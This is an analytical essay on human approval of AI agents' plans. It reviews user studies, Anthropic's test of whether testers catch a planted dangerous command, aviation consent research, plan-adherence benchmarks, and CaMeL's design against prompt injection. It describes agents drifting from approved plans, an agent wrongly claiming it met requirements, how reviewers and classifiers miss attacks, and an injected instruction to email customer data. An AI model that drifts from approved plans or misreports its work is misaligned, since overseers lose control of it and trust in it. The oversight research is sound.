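Shao and colleagues also made a version in which the user and the agent had to take turns, and gave both versions to professional travel planners and data analysts, with 20 sessions per task. In each profession, 70 per cent preferred the version without turns. The travel planners rated their satisfaction at 3.95 out of 5 without turns and 3.55 with them, though the quality of the plans was nearly the same (0.84 and 0.81). People might mind the delay from an approval gate less, because it imposes only a few turns, at moments that matter.

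*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) goes further in letting people revise a plan. It is a document editor for scientists in which an agent proposes a plan for a research question. Users can edit the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can also run one step, correct its output, change the remaining steps and continue. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, the agent proposes new ones.

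Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers each took two open questions from their own projects, working on one with Cocoa and the other through a chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer and no harder to use, and they often moved back and forth between planning and execution. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week.

This is the most open-ended work in any of these studies, and it suggests that people want to change a plan after seeing some results. But the comparison relied on participants' own ratings and interviews, not on an independent judgment of the research. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that shows an editable plan before it starts would have been another good comparison. Without one, we don't know whether people benefited from having a plan or from being able to revise it halfway. Grunde-McLaughlin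 and colleagues report that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting outputs than on any other kind of interaction. For work like this, approving a plan may take little time compared with checking the results.

### Approving a plan and supplying missing information

When the retailer's engineer moved the closure from Sunday to Tuesday, she gave the planner information it didn't have. If she had noticed that the plan copied the tables in an impossible order, she would have been catching a mistake that anyone with the same documents could have caught. Both can happen at the approval gate, but only catching the mistake requires one. She could have mentioned the busy Sundays in her original request, or answered a question about them while the agent went on reading the database.

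A clean test would separately vary whether the agent gets the person's extra knowledge at the start and whether anyone reviews its plan.

| | Nobody reviews the plan | A person reviews the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has only the request | A | B |
| Agent also has the person's knowledge | C | D |

The gain from review alone is D minus C, or B minus A if the reviewer knows nothing beyond the request. The gain from information alone is C minus A.

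Of these experiments, only the one by He and colleagues mostly isolates the effect of review, because the task description contained nearly everything that mattered and the participants had no private preferences about the alarms or the flights. Their review had little effect on average accuracy, which went from 0.54 without review to 0.47 when they only edited the plan and 0.56 when they also checked the actions.

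Magentic-UI with side information and Collaborative Gym both compare A with something like D, in which the agent gets the extra knowledge through the reviewer. Neither includes C, which researchers could easily add to the simulated tests by giving the side information or the hidden preferences to an agent working alone. If that agent did as well as the pair, the conversation would have helped only by delivering the information. Until someone runs that test, researchers can't attribute the full 21.6-point gain to plan approval.

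C has its own difficulty with real people, who often don't know what to tell the agent until they see what it intends to do. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a tool of the same name, which displays an agent's plan in a browser as a series of editable cards. Claude Code proposed a plan for training a small image-recognition model. After reading the training step, the user added that the agent should save a copy of the model every ten rounds of training, and then told it to keep the graphics processor more than 90 per cent busy. Neither addition corrected a mistake. The user might have included both in the original request, but many people would have thought of them only on seeing the step. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a controlled study, so it shows how review can draw out information but not how often it does.

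One benefit of showing people a plan is that it draws out information. To measure this, researchers could ask one group to write the fullest request they can before seeing any plan, and another to write a short request and then edit the plan. If the second group got better results, the plan would have prompted them to say things they wouldn't have thought of otherwise.

The answer would also affect how long the agent has to wait. If people mainly supply preferences, the agent can show its plan, start on the steps that are easy to undo and take in comments as they arrive. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more questions when a task was underspecified, and two of them wanted the questions all at once. If people mainly catch mistakes, the agent has to stop before any step that can't be undone. The engineer caught such a mistake with her other edit, which removed the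 step that deleted the old database. A comment on Wednesday morning would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

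## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch bad steps

An approval gate can stop a harmful step only if the reviewer notices it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large direct test of whether reviewers do. The company published it in August to explain why Claude Code would, by default, stop asking many users to approve each command.

### One dangerous command in a session

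Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

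The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). Auto mode's screening classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier let it through | 6 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5 per cent of those it let through, where a second check would have helped most.

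The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the upload of the retailer's customer data were the fortieth prompt of a session, an engineer who performed like these testers would have a chance of between about 5 and 17 per cent of stopping it.

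Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it can't explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few prompts. The size of the decline is a little uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the later positions, which would account for part of the decline.

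Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode partly for allowing longer uninterrupted work, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and developers whose projects were at risk might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual as well.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent. The classifier did do well against a different set of dangerous actions, which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to get past it. It missed 12 per cent of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards, though Anthropic had seen some of them while making the changes.

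Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the retailer's live migration. This conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because an engineer who has decided to watch one risky operation is looking for problems, whereas the testers saw a single bad command among routine ones, without warning. The experiment didn't measure how much better the engineer would do.

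### Looking for errors in a finished record

People also miss errors when they have several minutes and know to look for them. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants saw a web-browsing agent's finished answer and the record of its work, and had to decide whether the answer was right.

One study compared three ways of summarizing the record. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" summary described the result in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With each display, twelve people judged two wrong answers and one right answer, and they could always open the full record.

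| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification took about two minutes longer than the others. Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

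Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their later display with 12 other people, who each judged four answers with it and four with the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the original interface and 77 per cent with the later display, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more of the right answers.

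With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer, instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account, so a green tick appeared beside a requirement even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

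People who noticed a problem didn't always fix it. In the earlier sessions with the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price in six of the 12 attempts and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right total. Similarly, an engineer who spots something odd in a plan may approve a wrong correction.

Thirteen out of 24 is 54 per cent, about four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the conditions favoured the people judging answers. They knew errors were likely, and they could use the web freely, so many redid the task themselves. Several said they wanted a quicker method, because they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. All of them worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so the general public might well do worse.

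### Pilots who must consent

Aviation researchers studied a similar arrangement decades ago under the name "management by consent", in which automation proposes a goal or an action and the pilot has to agree before the automation proceeds. They were interested partly because digital messages were about to replace some radio calls from air traffic control. A message could load a new route into the aircraft's flight computer, and the pilot would only have to accept it.

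Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances (instructions on matters such as route and altitude). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and stopped.

Some of the conflicts were in the goal and others in how the automation carried it out, a distinction Olson and Sarter (1999) explain in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. A goal conflict arises when a clearance breaks some other constraint on the flight or is impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. An implementation conflict arises when the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

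Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots finding it hard to predict what it would do. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that appears to report the same research, adds that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The second finding is surprising, since we might expect suspicion to make people look harder.

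A later review, Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), gives a reason people miss extra actions. Pilots tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect. In some flight computers, choosing a different runway also deletes the altitude limits set for the descent. A pilot who asked only for the new runway has no reason to check those limits.

The same could happen if the retailer's executor turned off the nightly backup while switching the shop to the new database. The engineer would test whether customers could place orders, and the test would pass. Reviewers may miss an error even when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information missed the error because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

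In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) had nine airline pilots fly simulated descents and sent them deliberately flawed clearances among sound ones. The pilots caught 96 per cent of the 83 clearances that would have taken them into a thunderstorm, but only 55 per cent of 52 routing errors, such as a clearance for one runway that routed them through a point on the approach to another.

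Storms appeared on the same map as the aircraft's route, while a routing error could look like an ordinary change of plan. Pilots immediately recognized every storm error when the new route appeared on the map, but 52 per cent when they read the clearance as text and 56 per cent when they heard it by voice. They caught most of the storm errors they had first missed later, while reading the clearance back or entering it.

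In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, pilots caught 64 per cent of routing errors when the flight computer loaded the route itself and 42 per cent when they had to enter it by hand, though there were too few cases to be confident of the difference. Hahn and Hansman had worried that automatic loading would instead make pilots less aware of what they were accepting. Typing may have taken attention away from the route as a whole. If so, a reviewer who doesn't have to deal with individual commands may have more attention for the overall approach.

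These rates probably make human review look better than it is. Each flight contained two flawed clearances, and in one flight that the researchers describe in detail, there were only five clearances in total. A pilot who has just caught one error has good reason to look for another, unlike an engineer whose last 30 plans were fine.

### What carries over to plans

Reviewing a plan avoids some of the conditions under which people did badly. The reviewer usually reads the plan once, at the start, before she has had to answer 50 prompts. The plan also shows what each step is for. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, not because it contains a mistake.

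This advantage shrinks on open-ended work. If a job needs re-approval every hour, the plan changes become another stream of prompts, and each is harder to read than a command because the reviewer has to remember the previous plan. Several Magentic-UI users asked for a clearer display of what had changed. Zhu and Cai point out that the published tests of Magentic-UI don't show whether supervision with many approvals remains effective over long periods or across many tasks.

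In the aviation researchers' terms, closing the shop on its busiest night is a goal conflict, which the engineer can see in the plan. Connecting to the live server instead of the spare one is an implementation conflict, the type of fault pilots found hardest, and approving the plan does not help her catch it.

Someone or something still has to check the commands. Anthropic's experiment suggests that software would usually do this better than a person, at least for clearly dangerous commands. It therefore makes sense for the engineer to review the plan and for software to screen the commands that follow.

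Some faults in the plan itself are hard to see because they are omissions. If the planner leaves out a backup step, no line in the plan looks suspicious, and the reviewer has to notice that the step is missing. A long plan makes this harder because the reviewer has more steps to keep in mind and more reason to assume that one of them covers the backup.

The thunderstorm results suggest displaying a plan's steps beside the facts they might conflict with. Next to the step that copies the orders, the software could show how many existing rows the new database would reject. The engineer would then see that there were several thousand before she approved anything, without having to wonder whether old orders might have strange dates. The software should get this count by querying the database rather than from the planner's description, because a mistaken planner could report zero and falsely reassure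 her.

### Planted flaws in long plans

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch flaws planted in long plans written by agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 13 per cent of people doubted the faulty plans, but those were short plans for everyday tasks, so the similarity to the testers' 13.6 per cent is probably a coincidence.

The closest match is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that makes people think before they accept a machine's output. The researchers put an incorrect step into some AI-written plans and left a necessary step out of others, then gave everyone the same plans with different interruptions. The plans were for writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app, and each came with a finished AI draft, around 500 words long in the examples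 described. Participants could therefore judge a plan partly by its result, which reviewers can't do at an approval gate because the plan hasn't been carried out yet.

Other recent work plants flaws for different purposes. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts flaws into the designs of published machine-learning experiments to test whether AI models can find them. To confirm that the flaws were real, people compared each original design with its altered version and chose the sounder one, which is much easier than finding a fault in a single design. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a test of whether an AI auditor helps researchers find errors in a paper that an agent has written, but the agent has already finished the work by then.

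*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. These measures concern actions an agent has already taken, but a company could adapt them to plans by recording how long each plan waits and whether the reviewer finds any planted flaw.

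A separate experiment on plans would take a lot of expert time. Researchers would need about 385 reviews of flawed plans to measure a detection rate near one half to within five percentage points. If only one plan in 20 had a flaw, so that reviewers didn't come to expect one, researchers would need about 7,700 reviews in total. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take almost 1,300 hours of work by people who understand the systems involved.

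A company whose engineers already approve plans every day could run such an experiment for much less money. It could occasionally insert a flawed plan into the normal queue, record the decision, and discard the plan before anything runs, as Anthropic's vendor did with single commands. The ordinary plans would need no extra review, and the engineers would be judging work on their own systems. The company would also need to record how often they reject a good plan or make it worse, because engineers who send almost everything back would also have a high detection rate.

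## Benchmark tests of whether agents keep to their plans, and what fixed plans cost

Approving a plan, even after careful review and revision, means little if the agent then does something else. Developers tend to assume that agents will follow their plans. Researchers have recently begun to measure plan adherence, which is how closely an agent's actions match its stated plan. They have also measured the opposite risk, that an agent that follows its plan exactly will fail when conditions change.

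No person approves anything in these tests. The software or the model supplies the plan, and the agent starts work at once. For most of the tasks, the researchers know the correct end state beforehand, such as a bug fix that passes a set of tests. The results therefore apply more to jobs like the retailer's migration than to finding out why customers abandon their baskets.

### Scoring a run against its plan

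In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code to fix reported bugs. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Nothing in the software makes the model follow this plan.

They ran SWE-agent with four models under eight versions of the plan, mostly on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects. Software labelled each action with the phase it belonged to, then gave each run three scores between 0 and 1:

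- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that the agent began in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any other kinds of activity the agent added.

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

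(phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.91. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.63. To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software.

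The table gives average overall compliance when the software repeated the standard plan to the model every five steps.

| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Runs that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Without the reminders, compliance was lower for DeepSeek-V3 and about the same for the other three. A score of 0.75 is slightly below the 0.77 an agent gets if it skips one of the four phases and adds one kind of unplanned work. GPT-5 mini did roughly that, usually leaving out the reproduction test and often running tests the plan hadn't mentioned.

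On average, compliance was 13 per cent lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose answers the models are less likely to have seen in training. The comparison covers just 31 bugs, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model could fix.

The measure is also coarse. If the retailer's executor rehearsed the copy on the live server instead of the spare one, it would still get full marks for rehearsing. Testing the finished work may also miss such a departure. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 changes to working software for a benchmark. Each change broke a documented behaviour while the project's existing tests still passed. In one example, a program that should have counted only exact matches as correct also accepted answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer measured the same thing.

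### When following the plan helps

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan significantly more closely in runs where they fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed a weak tendency in the same direction and GPT-5 mini showed one in the opposite direction, but neither was statistically significant. These correlations are weak evidence of whether following the plan affects success. GPT-5 mini, for example, took shortcuts on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was less likely to fix.

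Experiments that change the plan give better evidence of its effect. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through most of the same phases even without it, and large for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four. A developer could easily add such reminders to an approved plan. The reminders also keep the purpose of the work in text that people can read, which fits the earlier argument that an executor needs no lasting goal of its own.

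Agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it then submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught. DeepSeek-R1 did badly with several of the altered plans, but largely because it began to write its commands in the wrong format, so its results are weak evidence about planning. Adding a sensible phase could also hurt. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the project's existing tests, probably because their long output distracted it from the bug. In the experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, people who could edit a plan used the delete button far more than any other, and these results suggest that deleting steps may make an agent perform worse.

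Agents also sometimes carried out phases that the plan left out. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests when the plan omitted them, and Devstral-small wrote them before patching when the plan put them afterwards. Extra tests are harmless, but the same behavior could destroy data. The retailer's engineer struck out the step that deleted the old database, and her edit protects the data only if the software also denies the executor permission to delete it.

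Following the plan sometimes caused the failure. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers accounted for chance. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed its instructions and written a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the model kept changing its patch to pass it. Without a plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug. It may have remembered some of these fixes from training, but the problem is real, and an approved plan could cause it just as easily.

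### Plans that agents write for themselves

Someone approving an agent's plan usually sees one the agent wrote for that job, whereas SWE-agent's plan was the same for every bug. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to plan approval in this respect. It tested three models on household chores in a simulated home, on SWE-bench Verified, and on two sets of web tasks, WebArena and Mind2Web.

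The model first declared which of four kinds of plan it would use:

- a predefined plan, which is a fixed list of steps;
- a sequential plan, which the agent revises as results come in;
- a hierarchical plan, which divides the goal into subgoals;
- a search plan, which sets out several alternatives to try.

It then wrote the plan and passed it as text to a general-purpose executor that used ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. A run counted as keeping to the plan only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Extra actions between the steps were allowed.

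Depending on the model, agents kept to the plan in 22 to 27 per cent of runs on the household tasks, 12 to 25 per cent on SWE-bench, 28 to 45 per cent on Mind2Web and 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena. They kept to longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, agents kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven (the retailer's engineer approved a six-step plan), and almost none of the longer ones.

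These figures probably make the agents look less faithful to their plans than they were. One missed step fails the whole run, even if the step turned out to be unnecessary. On the household tasks, two of the three models mostly declared sequential plans, which an agent is supposed to revise. People also find this hard to judge. Two annotators who each read 100 household runs agreed on only 71 of them (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The software agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages are therefore rough, but the decline with length is too steep to dismiss.

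Oota and colleagues then built a separate executor for each kind of plan, so that software, rather than the model, kept the agent to the plan's steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when it had the plan only as text and when it used the executor matching its declared plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 48.0, then 72.1 | 54.0, then 66.7 | 15.3, then 56.0 |
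| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0, then 41.5 | 22.3, then 31.3 | 12.6, then 25.7 |
| WebArena | 47.2, then 46.0 | 33.8, then 40.4 | 30.4, then 43.2 |
| Mind2Web | 3.8, then 5.1 | 3.6, then 3.4 | 4.3, then 11.3 |

Success rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. This matters for products such as Gemini CLI, which give the executor an approved plan as text. Better adherence may not explain the whole gain, because the hierarchical and search executors also called the model more often.

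The paper's headline figures for DeepSeek-V4 are higher, at 92 per cent on the household tasks and 44 per cent on SWE-bench, because they come from using the single best kind of plan for every task. On the household tasks that was search, which carries out up to four alternative plans, each in a freshly reset home, and keeps the best result. The retailer could do this on a spare server but not on its only live shop. The models also showed no reliable ability to choose the right kind of plan for a particular task. Their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks.

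An agent could succeed without finishing its plan. With predefined plans, DeepSeek-V4 fixed about 37 per cent of the SWE-bench bugs. In one set of runs that was checked in detail, however, it completed every planned step within its limit of 24 actions only 1 per cent of the time. Most of its successes must therefore have come from runs in which it did not finish the plan. A person who approved those plans because they ended with thorough testing would have been wrong to assume that the testing took place.

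Plan approval depends on a reviewer being able to recognize a plan that will work. Another language model scored the household plans from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. Its scores hardly predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. However, most plans scored well, which left little variation to correlate, and a person who knows the system may judge better than a model.

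### Fixed plans and plans that change

The same experiments compared agents with no overall plan, agents that kept to a fixed plan, and agents that revised their plan as they went. The fixed-plan agents could adapt how they carried out a step but couldn't change which steps came next. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | No overall plan | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
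|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| Household tasks, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
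| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

The effect of fixing a plan varied across these tests. Revising the plan helped every model on the household tasks, where the agent often has to find an object before it knows where to go next. On SWE-bench, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan. Results on WebArena showed no consistent pattern, and DeepSeek-V4 did best there with no overall plan.

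*Plan-and-Act* (2025) describes an agent that completed 53.94 per cent of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. Its success rate was about ten percentage points higher with replanning than with a static plan, partly because a static planner couldn't know what pages would contain and left the executor to analyse them. But the researchers had also trained the planner on extra examples of replanning, so the gain includes the effect of that training.

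*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that, on 158 hard WebArena tasks, static plans gave more consistent results than plans the agent kept updating. Agents that updated their plans often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked a subtask as finished too early. This comparison is also confounded, because the static plans used separate planners and executors, while a single agent did both jobs in the version that updated its plan.

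Replanning has a clearer advantage when something goes wrong that the plan didn't allow for. In a robot experiment in *AEROS* (2026), an alignment step failed 30 per cent of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials. Replanning after every step succeeded in all 100, but took an average of five planner runs instead of one. The failure rate the researchers chose almost entirely determines the size of the gain, since a fixed plan with no recovery step fails whenever the alignment does.

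*DynaHarness* (2026) reports a larger robot test, with 800 attempts by each system. The system that could replan succeeded in 74.00 per cent of attempts, and the fixed-plan system in 63.75 per cent. Replanning alone may not account for the difference, because the first system could also substitute one capability for another and insert recovery steps. It called its planner an average of 3.6 times per attempt (2,875 calls in total), while the fixed-plan system called its planner once per attempt.

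If a person had to approve the result of each extra planner call, and each approval took 15 minutes as in the earlier worked example, the 2.6 extra calls would add 39 minutes to each job. They would also raise the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, so replanning would save time over keeping the fixed plan only if a failed job wasted more than 6.3 hours. Many of the extra calls may have barely changed the plan, however, and needed no approval.

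Fixed plans have the advantage of failing quickly. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) tested an agent with a static plan. Its success rate dropped to nearly zero when events contradicted the plan's assumptions, but it stopped sooner than more adaptive agents, which kept using time and computing power. If a person is available to approve a new plan, stopping early may be more useful than continuing to improvise.

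### Replanning only after a failure

The most encouraging result for plan approval comes from a compromise between these approaches, in which agents write a complete plan and revise it only if a step fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared these agents with agents that chose each step after seeing the last result. Both kinds looked up facts in databases or Wikipedia to answer questions such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees.

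Planning ahead and working step by step were about equally accurate in most of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but planning ahead usually needed a third to a half as much input text. On one set, GPT-5 mini answered 90.1 per cent of questions correctly with a full plan and 91.2 per cent step by step, but the step-by-step agent processed more than four times as much text because it had to resend its instructions and all its tool descriptions to the model at every step.

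In some cases a full plan produced far more accurate answers. On another set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.5 per cent correctly with a full plan and 69.1 per cent step by step. It repeated an identical lookup at least once on 29 per cent of these questions when working step by step, compared with 2 per cent when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes it more likely to repeat itself. However, a Qwen model did much better step by step on the Wikipedia questions, scoring 61.5 per cent compared with 51.7 per cent with a full plan.

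This arrangement would suit an approval gate, because the person would need to look again only after a failure. But it works only if software can detect the failure, which in these tests meant that a step returned no valid result. The retailer's all-zero dates would trigger a new plan, while wrongly rounded prices would go undetected because every command would appear to succeed. The researchers limit their conclusion to well-defined questions with stable tools, and expect that working step by step may still be better for exploration.

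### Fixing the sequence for security

Some designers fix the plan in advance to guard against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or documents an agent reads. If the agent chooses its next action after reading such text, the attacker can influence the choice.

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), chooses actions before any model reads the untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values the program requests, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program.

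An attacker might write an instruction in an order's delivery notes telling the agent to email the customer table to a certain address. The model that reads the notes can't send anything, and the program has no step for sending the table, so the instruction has no effect. The attacker could still corrupt a value, for example by supplying a false address for a message that the program sends. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks that record against security rules before using a tool.

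The drop in task success was fairly small on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence.

CaMeL is attractive for plan approval because a person could read the program and know that the software would run those steps and no others. This avoids the drift that Oota and colleagues found when an agent receives its plan as text. But the program can't include steps that depend on reading something first. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner has to write the steps without seeing the email.

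Open-ended work includes many such requests, so its losses could be much larger than the seven points on AgentDojo. An agent investigating abandoned baskets would have to read customers' complaints to decide what to look into next, and any complaint could contain an attack. A designer could accept that risk and let the planner read them. Or a person could authorize the work in stages, as Zhou and Zhang propose, and approve a new fixed program for each stage, which would mean more waiting.

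## Usage data, surveys and interviews from deployed coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can see how people treat approval gates in ordinary work. Anthropic has published the most figures of this kind. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. It interprets this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations.

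### Why people reject so many plans

A plan gives people more to object to than a command does. Suppose people judged each decision in a plan with exactly the care they give to a permission prompt, objected to 3 per cent of them, and rejected any plan that contained an objectionable decision. They would reject a plan with 16 independent decisions

1 − 0.97^16 = 39 per cent

of the time. Many plans are shorter and their decisions aren't independent, but a gap of this size doesn't have to come from closer attention.

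Plans may also be vaguer than commands, or more often wrong. An agent has usually decided what a command is for by the time it asks to run it, but when planning it has to guess at things nobody has told it, such as the user's preferences or which night the shop is busy.

Some users probably reject a plan to improve it. Developers describe revising a plan with an agent repeatedly until they are satisfied. If users rejected 39 per cent of plans at every round and always asked for another version, they would read an average of 1 / 0.61 = 1.64 versions. At 15 minutes per review, as in the earlier example, the extra reviews would add an average of almost ten minutes to each job before any work began. The delay would be shorter for a user who is still at the keyboard.

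People also choose when to ask for a plan. They probably ask for one when the task is unclear and they expect to have opinions about it, so the 39 per cent figure may not apply to people whose employers require a plan for every job.

Nobody has reported how many of the rejections were right, and the number can't be worked out from the rejection rate. If 30 plans in 100 are seriously wrong, 39 rejections could include all, some or none of those 30. Anthropic could learn more by carrying out a sample of rejected plans on copies of the projects and comparing the results with those of the versions that users accepted.

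The 97 per cent approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it put the approval rate at 93 per cent. The increase since then could reflect safer commands, less careful users or a different way of counting, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

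### How people avoid the prompts

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. In Claude Code, they can write allow-rules, which let shell commands that match a pattern run without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written at least one. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files or send data. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost all users with rules have one that is practically unlimited, and in the second, about half do.

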